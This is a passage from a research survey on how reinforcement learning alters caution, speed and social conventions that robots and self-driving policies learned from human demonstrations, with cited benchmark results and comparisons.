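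Asking people to compare robot videos avoids these problems, but their judgments can miss harm. Navasardyan and colleagues found that reviewers sometimes overlooked brief harmful events and sometimes cited speed as a reason for their choice. In another set of human judgments, evaluators often called two successful attempts equally good even when they differed in retries or minor harm. Both groups were watching recordings, so the robot could not hurt them or damage their belongings. By contrast, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* states that users typically prefer a robot to keep clear of obstacles, even if its path takes longer. A reward learned from comparisons may therefore depend on whether the robot could harm the people making them.

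## What reinforcement learning does to demonstrated behavior

After RL, robots often complete a task in ways that nobody demonstrated. The formula for RL with a KL penalty predicts this whenever another way of doing the task earns more reward, as with the careful and hasty mug carriers. A robot that stops hesitating over a mug may have become less cautious, or it may just have stopped making mistakes. Telling these apart requires measuring force, clearance (the distance from obstacles) or collisions for the same policy before and after RL, and such measurements seem to be rare.

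### Shortcuts and new techniques

*ExoStart* (Si, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used human demonstrations to help train a three-fingered robot hand. An operator wore a glove-like exoskeleton with the same joints as the robot hand, which let them feel the objects while sensors recorded each finger. Software converted the 9 to 15 recordings of each task into movements that obeyed a simulator's physics. The RL policy was then trained from both normal starting positions and situations partway through those movements, with a reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise.

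The demonstrations therefore influenced where practice began, but the reward did not depend on whether the policy moved like the operator. Si and colleagues report that the policy sometimes took shortcuts and moved its joints very fast. They added rules that ended an episode early to discourage this, but some differences remained, such as the policy learning to unscrew a nut with two fingers when the operator had used three.

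Using two fingers is probably harmless for a nut, though it might give a weaker hold on something heavy. The fast joint movements are more worrying because a fast finger hits harder, and the researchers treated them as undesirable. A third change clearly hurt performance on the task. The simulator let solid objects sink into each other slightly, so the policy learned to install a light bulb by pushing it through the thin walls of the connector. It succeeded in 98% of simulated attempts, but the version that ran on the real robot succeeded in only one of 50.

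According to Si and colleagues, forcing the policy to match the demonstrations could prevent it from finding better solutions, but leaving it unconstrained usually produces some unwanted behavior.

RL can also replace a demonstrated technique with a different one. In one simulated task, a VLA had to move a can next to a pot. It learned from demonstrations to grasp the can, but during RL it learned to push the can into place instead, a kind of shortcut that researchers have named "pushcut". Pushing a closed can across a clear table is harmless and perhaps better than grasping it, since the robot can't drop the can. Pushing would be riskier with an open cup of coffee, or with any object on a table that also holds a laptop. A reward for success alone would be the same in all these cases unless a spill or a damaged laptop counts as failure.

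### Faster movements

Some researchers use RL specifically to speed robots up. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyTrim*, give each successful attempt a bonus for finishing in fewer steps:

$$R_{\text{step}} = \frac{\max(0,\; S_{\text{base}} - S)}{S_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $S$ is the number of steps the attempt took, and $S_{\text{base}}$ is a budget of about 1.3 times the original policy's average. If successful mug deliveries average 200 steps, the budget is 260. A careful delivery in 200 steps then earns a bonus of 0.23, and a hasty one in 150 steps earns 0.42, each on top of 1 point for success.

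On one set of simulated LIBERO tasks, this bonus alone lowered the success rate of π0.5 from 97.8% to 93.7%, because the policy pursued shortcuts it could not reliably repeat. With an added penalty for attempts that were much shorter or longer than other successful attempts from the same starting point, success recovered to 97.5%, and the average number of steps fell from 108 to 62. The penalty makes the robot more consistent but not necessarily more careful, because a robot that always hurries by the same amount incurs almost no penalty.

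The speed gains carried over to a real arm after further training on real demonstrations. The time to flip a mug fell from 14.6 to 7.6 seconds, and the time to hang one up fell from 15.6 to 8.7 seconds, with no drop in success rate.

This looks like a real improvement for the tasks tested. In simulation, the original policy often hesitated and jittered near its target, while the new one moved there directly. Results from other models also suggest that much of the wasted time had little to do with human demonstrators' caution. On the same LIBERO tasks, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT originally took about 110 steps and GR00T took 67. After RL, all three took between 57 and 62. Since GR00T was already close to that range before RL, the extra steps π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT took probably came mostly from quirks of those models.

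However, a careful person also slows down near a target, and the bonus favors removing that slowness as much as it favors removing jitter. *PolicyTrim* measures success and speed but not force, clearance or collisions, so its results can't show whether the robot put things down harder. Its training included a KL penalty, but the number of steps still nearly halved.

Robots can speed up even without such a bonus. *VLA-RL* (2025) reports that episodes gradually became shorter as training succeeded, and interprets this as the model learning more efficient movements. If failed attempts run until a time limit, though, part of the change could come from failures becoming rarer, which shortens the average episode even if successful attempts take as long as before.

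Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning*, mostly avoided this problem by looking at the fastest tenth of attempts. These attempts averaged 67 steps for a policy cloned from ten demonstrations per task and 42 steps after RL. To open a simulated window, the cloned policy moved the arm up, then down and forward, while the RL policy moved it straight to the handle.

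The direct route is better if nothing is in the way, but it would be harmful if the arm had been rising to clear a laptop. In this case a script had produced the demonstrations, so no human habit disappeared.

The training method also favored speed. Alongside RL, it used behavior cloning on the policy's own successful attempts, but only those no longer than the longest original demonstration. An attempt could therefore be excluded even if the robot finished the task, because it took extra time to go around a new obstacle.

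Practice more than doubled the successes per hour of Amin and colleagues' π*0.6 on some tasks, and part of the gain came from reliability rather than speed. If failures fell from 40% to 20% of attempts, for example, attempts would also have to become about a third shorter to double the hourly rate. The rule against spilling coffee protected one aspect of care, but successes per hour do not measure how hard the robot pressed or how close it came to people.

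### Forgetting and collapse

RL sometimes destroys a learned skill without replacing it with a better one. An early example comes from *Video PreTraining* (2022), which trained a policy on videos of people playing Minecraft. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) reports that when the researchers on that project removed the KL penalty, training progressed at first and then collapsed. They attributed this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a policy loses earlier abilities while learning something new.

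Forgetting can happen because RL rewards only the parts of a task that the policy currently reaches. A robot that is still learning to grasp a mug gets no reward for knowing how to set it down, so changes that improve the grasp may damage the later skill. If the task requires the lost skill, the robot may eventually relearn it through RL. But RL provides no incentive to relearn a careful manner that the reward doesn't measure.

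Wang, Xiang and colleagues also saw severe failures with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used RL algorithm. PPO limits how far each update moves the policy, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. Across ten simulated tasks, ordinary PPO averaged 24% success and scored zero on five. The policy cloned from ten demonstrations per task averaged 70%, and combining RL with self-cloning averaged 93%.

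Cloning made training much more stable, but these numbers are weak evidence of forgetting. The PPO version did not receive the ten demonstrations, so it may never have learned the skill on some tasks.

A policy can also avoid collapse without a cloning term. Poyarkov and colleagues trained OpenVLA with ordinary PPO on simulated tasks, and it reached 92% success under familiar conditions after two million steps of practice. They trained only a small add-on and left the original parameters fixed, which may have preserved the model's existing abilities.

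*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) gives a more optimistic picture. The study trained two VLAs, π0 and GR00T N1.5, on sets of ten LIBERO tasks, one task at a time, and measured how much success on earlier tasks fell as the models learned later ones. During each new task, the models also trained on a sample of demonstrations from earlier tasks (experience replay).

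When the sample contained 20% of each old task's data, success on old tasks fell by an average of 3 percentage points for GR00T and did not fall for π0. Small policies trained from scratch lost 13 to 25 points. With a 2% sample, the VLAs lost roughly 10 to 20 points and the small policies 40 to 50.

The resistance to forgetting depended on replay. When the VLAs trained only on the new task, success on old tasks fell by 56 to 76 points. Some knowledge survived even then, since a little fine-tuning quickly restored the old skills.

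All of this training used behavior cloning, and the tests measured whether the robot completed tasks, so the results don't show that a careful manner would persist through RL. In these experiments, old demonstrations helped the model retain one skill while it learned another. If RL rewarded speed, replayed demonstrations of slow carrying would oppose the reward on the same task. Testing whether replaying a few careful demonstrations during RL preserves their pace would still be worthwhile, because it would take little effort.

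### Staying close to the demonstrations

Developers can keep a policy close to its demonstrations by adding a term to the RL objective. Poyarkov and colleagues compared two such terms, a KL penalty relative to a cloned policy and a behavior cloning loss on the original demonstrations. The table shows success rates in familiar conditions and after changes to the objects, instructions or starting positions.

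| Training | Practice steps | Familiar | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | None | 82% | 62% |
| PPO | 1 million | 75% | 64% |
| PPO starting from the clone | 1 million | 87% | 69% |
| PPO with cloning term | 1 million | 91% | 74% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 1 million | 93% | 77% |
| PPO | 2 million | 92% | 77% |

Both terms made training more efficient, and the KL penalty roughly halved the practice needed. Merely starting from the cloned policy helped less.

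Poyarkov and colleagues also reversed the usual order of the divergence, which could help preserve careful behavior. A policy that completely drops a gentle style used by half the demonstrators would incur an infinite penalty in this order, but only a small one in the usual order. A cloning term has the same advantage, because its loss grows without limit as the probability of a demonstrated action approaches zero.

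The cloning term applies only to situations in the recordings. The KL penalty also applies to situations the robot reaches during practice, but the cloned policy may be unreliable in those the recordings don't cover.

Neither term could have preserved a careful manner for long in this experiment, because the researchers kept each at full strength for only the first 100,000 steps and then reduced it to zero over the next 200,000. For the remaining 700,000 steps, nothing in the objective tied the policy to its demonstrations. This schedule makes sense because its purpose was to speed up learning. The experiment also would not have shown the loss of human habits, since a motion planner generated the demonstrations.

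A stricter approach is to keep the cloned policy permanently and let RL make only small corrections to it. Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, froze a cloned policy and trained a second network to adjust its output at every step:

$$a_t = a_t^{\text{base}} + a_t^{\text{res}}$$

The developer can limit the size of the correction $a_t^{\text{res}}$. If the cloned policy aims for a point 10 centimeters from a laptop and corrections can't exceed 1 centimeter, the robot aims no closer than 9 centimeters. But the limit applies only to the current step, and corrections can move the robot into situations where the cloned policy behaves differently, so the whole path may change by more than a centimeter.

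On a real two-armed robot with five-fingered hands, the method raised success at putting a woolly ball in a container from 14% to 64% after about 15 minutes of practice. It raised success at passing a package between the hands and placing it in a container from 23% to 64% after about 76 minutes. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

Ankile and colleagues call the frozen policy an "implicit safety constraint" and say that policies trained without it became faster but too aggressive to use on real robots. This is one of the most direct reports that RL can make robots rougher, but they report no measurements of force or collisions. The real robot also had force limits and software to prevent it from hitting itself, so the frozen policy was not its only protection.

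The main drawback is that the robot can't learn a fundamentally different strategy, which would rule out some useful discoveries along with harmful shortcuts. If the demonstrators were rough, the corrected policy would probably stay rough.

People can also intervene during RL. Someone who takes over when the arm approaches a laptop prevents that accident and adds an example of what to do instead. Ankile and colleagues mention earlier work that used human help mainly to help the robot find successful behavior, a different purpose from keeping it gentle. Interventions may also miss gradual changes. A person will probably stop an arm that is about to hit something, but may not react if it carries a mug slightly faster each day, which fits Amin and colleagues' experience with correcting speed.

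### Collisions before and after RL

*SafeDojo* (2026) provides a rare matched comparison of collisions because it uses several RL methods to train the same starting policy further. That policy is a version of OpenVLA-OFT cloned from collision-free demonstrations of LIBERO tasks to which Hu and colleagues added obstacles.

Three of the methods, PPO, WMPO and WoVR, rewarded only success. In WMPO and WoVR, the policy practices inside a learned video model. SafeVLA (2025) and SafeDojo also penalized collisions. The table shows averages over 16 tasks. Success is for the kind of obstacle layout used in training, with obstacles near the target. In the new layouts, obstacles stood farther from the target but in the robot's path.

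| Policy | Success | No collision, training layouts | No collision, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone before RL | 52.1% | 63.9% | 70.6% |
| PPO | 54.1% | 61.4% | 70.4% |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 64.4% | 68.3% |
| WoVR | 50.6% | 59.5% | 74.3% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 71.3% | 75.9% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 72.8% | 73.8% |

RL for success alone did not consistently make the robot collide more. WoVR had more collisions than the clone on the training layouts but fewer on the new ones. Every rate for an individual task is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 episodes per task, or 800 for each average. With so few episodes, PPO's 2.5-point drop on the training layouts could easily be chance.

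PPO is a weak test of whether RL erodes caution, because it barely changed success or episode length. WMPO is a more informative test because it raised success by 8.5 points and shortened episodes by about 5%. Its collision-free share stayed almost the same on the training layouts and fell by only 2.4 points on the new ones.

The reward may have protected collision avoidance indirectly. *SafeDojo* points out that a collision in these tasks can block the arm, loosen its grip or push the target away, so a policy that often collides also tends to fail. This fits the theoretical prediction that careful behavior survives when it helps to earn reward. These results don't cover the harder case of passing close to a seated person, which saves time and usually doesn't interfere with the task.

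Comparisons outside this benchmark also don't show how RL affects safety when the reward has no collision penalty. Fan and colleagues found the two RL-tuned policies they tested about as safe as cloned ones, but they gave no results for the same models before RL. Zou and colleagues measured collisions before and after RL and found a large improvement, but their reward explicitly penalized collisions.

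### Making collisions costly

SafeVLA and SafeDojo treat safety as a constraint. The policy should maximize success while keeping its expected safety cost below a budget. SafeDojo estimates this cost without risking a real robot. A video model predicts what would happen after a sequence of actions, one network judges how close the robot is to success, and another predicts the chance of contact with an obstacle at each step. Each imagined attempt then gets the score

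$$A = A^r - \eta A^c$$

where $A^r$ is how much better its task reward is than that of other attempts from the same start, in standard deviations, and $A^c$ is how much higher its predicted contact cost is. The weight $\eta$ rises whenever the average cost exceeds the budget and falls when it doesn't. Suppose an attempt is one standard deviation above average on the task but two above average on contact. With $\eta = 0.2$ its score is 0.6, so RL reinforces it. With $\eta = 0.6$ the score is −0.2, so RL discourages it.

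Starting with a large weight can also reduce performance. On one task, starting at 0.6 instead of 0.2 lowered the share of episodes that succeeded without a collision from 58% to 26%, because the robot completed the task far less often.

On the training layouts, SafeDojo cut the average time in contact with obstacles from 18 steps per episode to 11. The improvement came largely from labels that the demonstrations lacked. For each group of tasks, the networks learned from 1,500 simulated recordings, half of which contained collisions. In a test on one task, removing the contact predictor lowered collision-free success from 48% to 38%. The KL penalty, which would have held the policy to its demonstrations, did not contribute to the improvement because its strength was set to zero.

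SafeVLA also reduced collisions, but it sometimes performed the task less well. On the longest tasks in the training layouts, its success rate fell from 45% to 38%, and its average episode length rose from 465 to 525 steps. Hu and colleagues' software filter, which changes commands while the robot is running, avoided collisions in 81.5% of episodes on the training layouts. But it lowered this policy's success rate from 52.1% to 32.4%, although it had raised π0.5's. Training the policy to avoid obstacles seems to interfere less with the rest of the task than correcting its commands as it runs, at least for this model.

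In a small number of trials on real arms, SafeDojo completed the task in 76% of attempts and did so without a collision in 70%. Its labels record only whether contact occurred, so a light brush counts the same as a hard blow, and passing a centimeter from someone's elbow carries no penalty.

### Gentleness built into the controller

Robots can also learn to handle things gently without human recordings. In *Models Matter*, Voigt and Haddadin (2026) had real robot arms learn 22 tasks through practice, each of which involved inserting a part such as a plug, key or socket into a tight opening. They varied how much knowledge of physics and of the task they built into the control system.

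Of the versions tested on all the tasks, the most destructive let RL choose forces directly, within a range scaled to the task. In total, it damaged or destroyed 26 objects with one RL algorithm and 31 with another. Even with the better algorithm for each task, it succeeded in only 27% of attempts on average. The researchers did not run the next version of force control on all the tasks because it broke too many parts.

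Their alternative, called Tactile Skill, divides insertion into fixed phases, such as approach, contact and alignment, and learns 33 adjustable parameters. It uses impedance control, which makes the arm behave roughly like a spring. For a simple spring, the force is

$$F = k(x_{\text{target}} - x)$$

where $k$ is the stiffness and $x$ is the arm's position. If the stiffness is 500 newtons per meter and an obstacle stops the arm 2 centimeters short of its target, the arm presses with 10 newtons. It doesn't keep pressing harder until something breaks. The real controller is more complicated and can add a planned pushing force, but Voigt and Haddadin credit its structure with limiting unwanted contact forces whatever parameters the robot learns. It caused no damage beyond normal wear and succeeded in every final test.

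This protection doesn't depend on the reward. If rough handling earns more reward, RL can remove a gentle habit that the policy learned from people, but the policy still can't command a force that the controller doesn't allow. The result also shows that rough handling during RL doesn't always mean a policy has lost gentleness it learned from people, since these robots hadn't learned any habits from people.

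The experiment did not include policies cloned from people, so it can't show how many of the broken parts would have stayed intact with human demonstrations. The controller also has to be given the part's target position, and its phases were designed for insertion. It can limit how hard a robot presses on a plug, but it can't determine whether the robot should carry a mug around a laptop or wait for someone to move their hand.

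## Conventions on roads and footpaths

Robots that share space with people have to follow human conventions, and self-driving cars have had to do this on public roads for years. Driving researchers have also trained the same policy with and without human data and compared how it behaves around other road users. Such comparisons are rare for robot arms.

### Why practice alone can settle on the wrong convention

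Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, and otherwise they collide. If a share $p$ of other drivers keeps right, a driver who keeps right passes safely with probability $p$ and one who keeps left with probability $1-p$, so the safer side is the one most other drivers use.

Robots that practice only with one another can't learn what $p$ is among people. Engineers often train driving policies by self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the vehicles in a simulator. The copies will probably settle on one side of the road because that prevents collisions, but it could be the left in one training run and the right in another. Policies from those two runs would then avoid collisions with their own copies but crash whenever they met each other.

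Right of way is similar. Traffic can flow whether the car on the main road or the car on the side road goes first, as long as both drivers expect the same order.

A robot can learn a simple convention from very little human data. Suppose 99% of drivers follow the local custom, whichever it is. A single recording of a driver keeping right then raises the odds of a keep-right custom by a factor of 99. The robot can keep to the same side as people without knowing their reasons for doing so.

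### Cloned driving with a reward for safety

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022), an early large experiment from the robotaxi company Waymo, combined behavior cloning with RL. It used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. The reward covered only safety, penalizing the car when it came within about a meter of another vehicle or the edge of the road. It did not cover red lights, lane choice or right of way, so the policy could learn those only by imitation.

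The table shows how often each policy collided or left the road in simulation, and how far it traveled along its route compared with the human driver. All four policies trained on the hardest tenth of the scenarios. In closed-loop imitation, the policy drove in the simulator and learned to match human behavior there, instead of only predicting recorded actions.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Progress, all scenarios |
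|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Cloning with RL | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combination of imitation and RL was clearly the safest in the hardest scenarios, but across all scenarios it was no safer than closed-loop imitation and made less progress. RL alone produced swerving and abrupt acceleration. In one example, the RL-only car slowed down in an intersection and another car hit it from behind.

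Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures of the combined policy and 40 of closed-loop imitation by type. Seven of the combined policy's failures involved moving into the wrong lane or merging badly, compared with none for imitation. In another 15, a vehicle hit the policy's car after the car had departed from the human driver's recorded movements. Imitation had six failures of this type. The other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and couldn't brake, so real drivers might have avoided some of these collisions.

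The sample is small, and the combined policy failed less often overall in difficult scenarios. But we would expect these lane errors if a reward for clearance competes with conventions it doesn't measure.

### Self-play with half an hour of human driving

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) tested whether self-play produces conventions that fail among people. They trained one policy to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving, then trained a second by self-play with a KL penalty for departing from the first. The reward was 1 for reaching a destination and 0 otherwise, and the simulation removed any car that crashed.

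The researchers tested each policy in 10,000 new traffic scenes, first with copies of the policy controlling all the cars, then with the policy controlling one car while the others replayed human driving.

| Policy | Collisions among copies | Collisions among human replays | Reached goal among human replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44% |
| Self-play only | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67% |
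| Self-play with human penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76% |

The policy trained only by self-play collided three times as often among replayed human drivers as among its own copies. The replayed cars' inability to react could explain part of the increase, but it applied to all three policies. Adding the human penalty nearly halved collisions with the replayed drivers. The resulting collision rate was still only about as low as the clone's, but the policy with the penalty reached its destination far more often.

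After reviewing 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky attributed the improvement partly to more human-like driving and partly to larger gaps between cars. A policy trained only with copies of itself can learn to drive very close to them, because it has learned to predict their reactions.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger successor that shows the effect on caution more clearly. It trained policies on about 60 years of simulated driving, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The table compares self-play alone with self-play regularized by 30 minutes to 3 hours of human driving.

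| Measure, among human replays | Self-play only | With human data |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with an at-fault collision | 2.1% | 0.6–0.7% |
| Share of those collisions with a speed change above 15 mph | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Average steps to finish | 38 | 64 |
| Average error along the direction of travel | 13.3 m | 5.6 m |

The slower pace is some of the best evidence so far that a human prior can preserve unrewarded behavior during RL. Later rewards were worth less, so the policy could increase its return by arriving quickly, as in the mug-carrying example. People usually aim to arrive on time rather than as early as possible, and the penalty kept the policy closer to their pace. The form of the penalty probably helped, since both driving studies used the order of the KL divergence that gives a large penalty for dropping something people often do.

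Cornelisse and colleagues also report that the regularized cars followed at greater distances, cut in less and yielded at intersections, though they based this on watching videos. The experiment can't show whether the cars learned conventions or just drove more cautiously. A slower car has more time to react, so it might have fewer and milder collisions even if it had learned nothing about who goes first.

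Human data made some results worse. With 30 minutes of it, the car left the road in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%. With only 10 minutes, the car caused fewer collisions than under self-play alone but was involved in more overall. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the regularized policies still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time.

More humanlike driving was not always safer. An imitation policy trained on 52 days of driving scored higher for realism than the regularized policy (0.755 against 0.725), but it caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. *SPACeR* (2025) combines the two approaches by using a large model of human driving to guide self-play.

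Both Cornelisse studies took their demonstrations only from the Waymo car that recorded each scene, because its movements were measured most accurately. The "human" habits in these experiments are therefore those of one company's vehicles, which may drive more cautiously than ordinary motorists.

### Driving without human recordings

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy without human driving data, using 1.6 billion kilometers of self-play in their simulator, Gigaflow. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 test scenes based on recorded traffic, where a simple driving formula controlled the other cars. The researchers judged five of these collisions avoidable and the policy's fault.

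The policy had no recordings to learn from, but its designers supplied many human conventions through the reward and the simulator:

- **Direction of travel.** The map gave each lane a direction, and the reward favored following it.
- **Lane position.** Cars earned reward for staying near the center of their lane.
- **Red lights.** Cars lost reward for crossing a stop line at a red light.
- **Reversing and comfort.** Cars lost reward for driving backward, accelerating hard or changing acceleration abruptly.
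- **Patience.** The small penalty for each passing moment stopped while a car was stationary, and red lights lasted at most 10 seconds, so that running one was never worthwhile for a car with a high red-light penalty.

The simulator also flipped some maps, which should discourage a policy from memorizing one side of the road. The policy did learn other skills through practice, including taking turns when two lanes merged and turning left across oncoming traffic. Self-play therefore seems able to teach a policy to negotiate with other cars, but in this experiment people had already chosen the main rules of the road.

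Gigaflow averaged 3 million kilometers between incidents, but this result is weaker evidence about human conventions because copies of the same policy controlled all the traffic in that test, with every driver set to prioritize safety.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tested which rules emerge when the reward omits them. They trained a similar but much smaller policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it on real roads. In 127 of 128 scenarios, it moved into the correct lane before turning, although for left turns it often changed lanes only one to three seconds beforehand.

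The policy did not learn to give way as human drivers do. In 63 scenarios, a car on a main road and one on a side road would have collided if neither had slowed down. The reward had no term for yielding at the line painted across the side road. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time, the reverse of the legal rule. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scenario. Copies of the policy could get through the junction reliably with one another, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

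The policy was also inconsistent at crosswalks. It stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting to cross. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it gave way 85% of the time, usually by driving behind them without stopping, and drove in front of them the other 15%.

Even an explicit rule sometimes failed. The reward penalized crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. The policy sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed. They could fix this by changing the reward, but they had no general formula for yielding and suggest learning it from human data instead.

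Gigaflow rarely broke stop-sign rules in the same tests. Sisask and colleagues point out that the main text of Gigaflow's paper mentions a penalty for running stop signs, while the appendix describes one only for red lights. The low violation rate therefore can't show that stopping at signs emerged without a reward.

### From Boston to Singapore

A policy that has learned one city's driving conventions may need to learn different ones in another. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used behavior cloning to train a policy on driving in Boston, then moved it to Singapore, where people drive on the left. Without further training, it reached its destination in only 42% of simulated scenarios.

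The researchers then trained the policy by self-play on a map of Singapore, with local speed limits and traffic density but no recordings of local drivers. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the Boston clone. Its success rate rose to more than 90%, and its score for similarity to real Singaporean driving rose from 0.679 to about 0.765.

This shows that one major convention can change without local demonstrations, because the map includes the direction of each lane. The map doesn't include how closely drivers in Singapore follow one another or how readily they let others merge, and the penalty might preserve Boston's habits in those respects. The similarity score improved, but it combines speed, spacing, collisions and staying on the road, so it can't show whether the policy learned any particular local courtesy.

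### Rolling stops and school buses

When a car already on public roads breaks a traffic law, public records usually don't support the conclusion that it learned to do so from people. In one well-known case, they point to a different explanation.

In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to disable a feature that let them roll through some all-way stops. The recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration listed explicit conditions for doing so, including a speed below 5.6 miles per hour and no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. Engineers had evidently programmed this behavior, so the car did not need demonstrations to acquire it, though the engineers may have been copying a common human habit.

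Common driving can differ from lawful driving. Many people roll through an empty intersection without stopping fully, so a policy cloned from ordinary drivers would probably do the same. A full stop could even lower its score for similarity to human driving. Yet a car that always stops fully may surprise the driver behind, who expects it to keep rolling. Developers who want lawful behavior have to select demonstrations that show it or add a rule or reward, and consider how other drivers will react.

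The origin of the behavior is unknown for school buses. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post summarizing the regulator's filing, NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped bus. Waymo filed a recall that December and said it had finished updating the affected cars on November 17.

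In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had counted happened after that update. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a defect that could make a car pass a bus after slowing or stopping. This resembles the behavior of an impatient driver, but it could result from misjudging the bus's signals, a programmed rule that released the car too early, or training that rewarded progress. NHTSA is investigating the causes and has not yet reached a finding. Waymo's attempt to fix the problem with software doesn't identify the cause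 either, since an update can change both programmed and learned behavior.

The cause of more assertive driving is similarly hard to trace. Waymo told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that it had been making its cars more assertive in traffic. The change was deliberate, but engineers could have made it by writing new rules, adjusting a reward or training on different human driving. Gigaflow shows that assertive driving doesn't require human examples. Its designers could make a trained policy more cautious or more aggressive without retraining it, by changing the reward weights they gave it as inputs.

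### Robots among pedestrians

Footpaths have fewer written rules than roads, so robots there depend more on customs such as passing on a particular side, not cutting between people who are talking, and waiting at a doorway. Researchers have recorded demonstrations of this behavior.

To build SCAND, a dataset released in 2022, Haresh Karnan and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin had four people steer a wheeled robot and a four-legged one through indoor and outdoor spaces. The dataset contains 8.7 hours of driving over 25 miles, with labels for situations such as crossing a street or moving against pedestrian traffic. For MuSoHu, released in 2023, people wearing a helmet fitted with cameras and other sensors walked through public spaces for about 20 hours in total.

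SCAND records motions that a robot can physically perform, but pedestrians may give a robot more room than they would give a person. MuSoHu records how people normally walk among others, but people approaching each other can also use eye contact and small shoulder movements, which a wheeled robot can't copy.

Web video offers far more training data. CityWalker, a navigation policy that researchers at New York University introduced in 2024, learned from thousands of hours of city walking and driving videos. Software estimated the camera's path through each video, and the policy learned to predict where the camera would go next. The researchers evaluated the policy largely by how closely its predicted direction matched a teleoperator's and by whether a real four-legged robot using it reached its destination.

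These measures are useful for navigation but only partly capture whether a policy follows convention. If a person passes a group on the left, a policy that passes equally politely on the right gets a large error, while one that heads in nearly the same direction as the person but brushes someone's shoulder gets a small error. Asking the pedestrians who met the robot would better test courtesy, and counting which side it passed on would better test convention.

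The evidence that walking customs carry over between places is weak. SCAND comes from Austin and MuSoHu mostly from the Washington, D.C., area, and people in both places generally keep right. A policy that behaved well in both could have learned to watch what others do or simply to keep right. Video from many cities provides more variety, but if half of it came from places where people keep left, a cloned policy that couldn't tell where it was would choose each side about half the time.

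Researchers could separate these explanations by testing one policy in two places with opposite customs, first unchanged and then after training it on a few minutes of local walking. If the convention is as simple as which side to pass on, that should be enough for the policy to learn it.

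## Written norms compared with demonstrated behavior

A robot might learn to keep right on a footpath from a few minutes of recorded walking, or from the written instruction "keep right" if it reliably followed that instruction. Some standards of careful behavior are much easier to put into words than to demonstrate, while others are much easier to demonstrate.

### What words and recordings can express

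A written norm might be "Never hand a knife to a baby, who could be badly cut. A toy knife is fine, but scissors are not." It prohibits something demonstrators would probably never do anyway, and a recording can't show whether a missing act was forbidden, impossible or just never useful. The norm also gives a reason, so a reader can work out that broken glass is prohibited too. The words "badly cut" indicate that the harm is worse than a mess on the floor, which would be hard to infer from a demonstrator's hand movements. The second sentence exempts toy knives and extends the rule to scissors.

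Words are much less useful for describing how to hand over a permitted object. "Pass the mug gently" doesn't specify how fast to move, how firmly to hold the mug, how close to come or when to let go. A ten-second demonstration with seven numbers per step and 20 steps per second contains 1,400 numbers, which specify one acceptable way to do it. Few people could describe how they loosen their grip as the receiver takes the weight, but a recording with force measurements would capture it.

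People can write down norms for speed, force and separation when they have a reason to, as they do in safety standards for robots that work beside people, such as ISO/TS 15066. But a speed limit only sets a maximum, and a considerate person often moves well below it.

### The same movement with a toy and a knife

A robot that fails to hand a knife to a baby may have refused, or it may lack the skill. To separate these explanations, *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs safe and dangerous scenes that require nearly the same movement. In one pair, the robot hands a baby either something harmless, such as a toy, or something dangerous, such as a knife. In another, it places a power bank on either a tray or a stovetop.

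One study trained four VLAs in simulation on 1,000 demonstrations, 100 for each of ten safe tasks. Software generated the demonstrations, and none included an unsafe instruction. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the unsafe ones. For example, π0's success rate at putting something harmful into a drinking glass rose from 0% early in training to 34% at the end. Across all ten pairs of safe and unsafe tasks, the fully trained π0 succeeded 36% of the time on the safe tasks and 33% on the unsafe ones.

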